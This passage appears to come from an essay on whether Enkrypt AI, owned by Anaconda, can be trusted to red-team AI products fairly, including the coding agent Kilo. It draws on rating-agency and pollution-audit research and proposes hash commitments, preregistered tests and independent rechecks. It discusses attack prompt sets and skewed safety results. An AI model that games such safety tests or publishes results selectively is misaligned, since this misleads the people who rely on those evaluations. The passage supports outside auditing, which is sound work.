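Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A, the safest grade, in 2006. Bad data and bad models contributed to that, so payment by borrowers can't explain all the downgrades. A study of ownership is closer to Anaconda's case. *Large Shareholders and Credit Ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) compared Moody's ratings with those of its competitor Standard & Poor's and found that Moody's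 was more generous to companies in which its two large shareholders had invested.

Moody's also had a valuable reputation to protect, which weakens the argument that Anaconda would never skew a test result because customers' trust is its main asset. Concern for its reputation restrains a company only if outsiders are likely to discover that it skewed a result.

The comparison with credit rating agencies is partly unfair to Enkrypt AI, because most of its customers pay to have their own systems tested and suffer if the test is wrong, whereas a borrower gains from a rating that is too high. The comparison does fit Enkrypt AI's public reports and any safety scores it gives to models in Anaconda's catalogue.

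An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows that changing how auditors are assigned, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

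*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws lessons for AI from audit systems in finance, health and environmental protection. It concludes that requiring audits of AI won't achieve much unless someone also designs the institutions around them. It matters who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor may see and publish. Nobody is likely to set up a central fund for testing coding agents soon, but Anaconda could arrange for test results to be rechecked without one.

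### How outsiders could check

Enkrypt AI could start by publishing its method with every result: the exact version of each product, the number of prompts and attempts, and the rules for judging an answer. Its CBRN paper included much of this information, but the August figures for MCP servers were published without it.

Publishing the test sets is harder, because a full collection of working attacks would help attackers and let developers train on the answers. Enkrypt AI could publish the harmless prompts and a sample of the harmful ones, and share the rest in confidence with a university or a government institute. Before testing, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full set. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single letter of the file changes the code. Anyone who later received the prompts could confirm that Enkrypt AI hadn't swapped out those that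 Kilo failed.

To rule out running five tests and publishing only one, which a hash can't prevent, Enkrypt AI would have to announce in advance which products it will test and how many times, then publish every result. The list should include Kilo and the models in Anaconda's catalogue, tested with the same prompts and the same judge as competitors. Publishing a test in which Kilo ranked below competitors would do more for Enkrypt AI's credibility than promising to be neutral.

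Outsiders also need to repeat some of the work. If Enkrypt AI shared its raw results, independent raters could assess a random sample of 400 answers with a few days' work and estimate the share of unsafe ones to within about 5 percentage points. That would expose a badly biased judge. Outsiders could test Kilo without permission, since its code is open.

Outside researchers may need permission to test closed products. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that AI companies' terms of service discouraged independent testing because researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. The paper asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Anaconda could make that promise for all its paid products, including Enkrypt AI's guardrails, and let researchers publish their findings without its approval.
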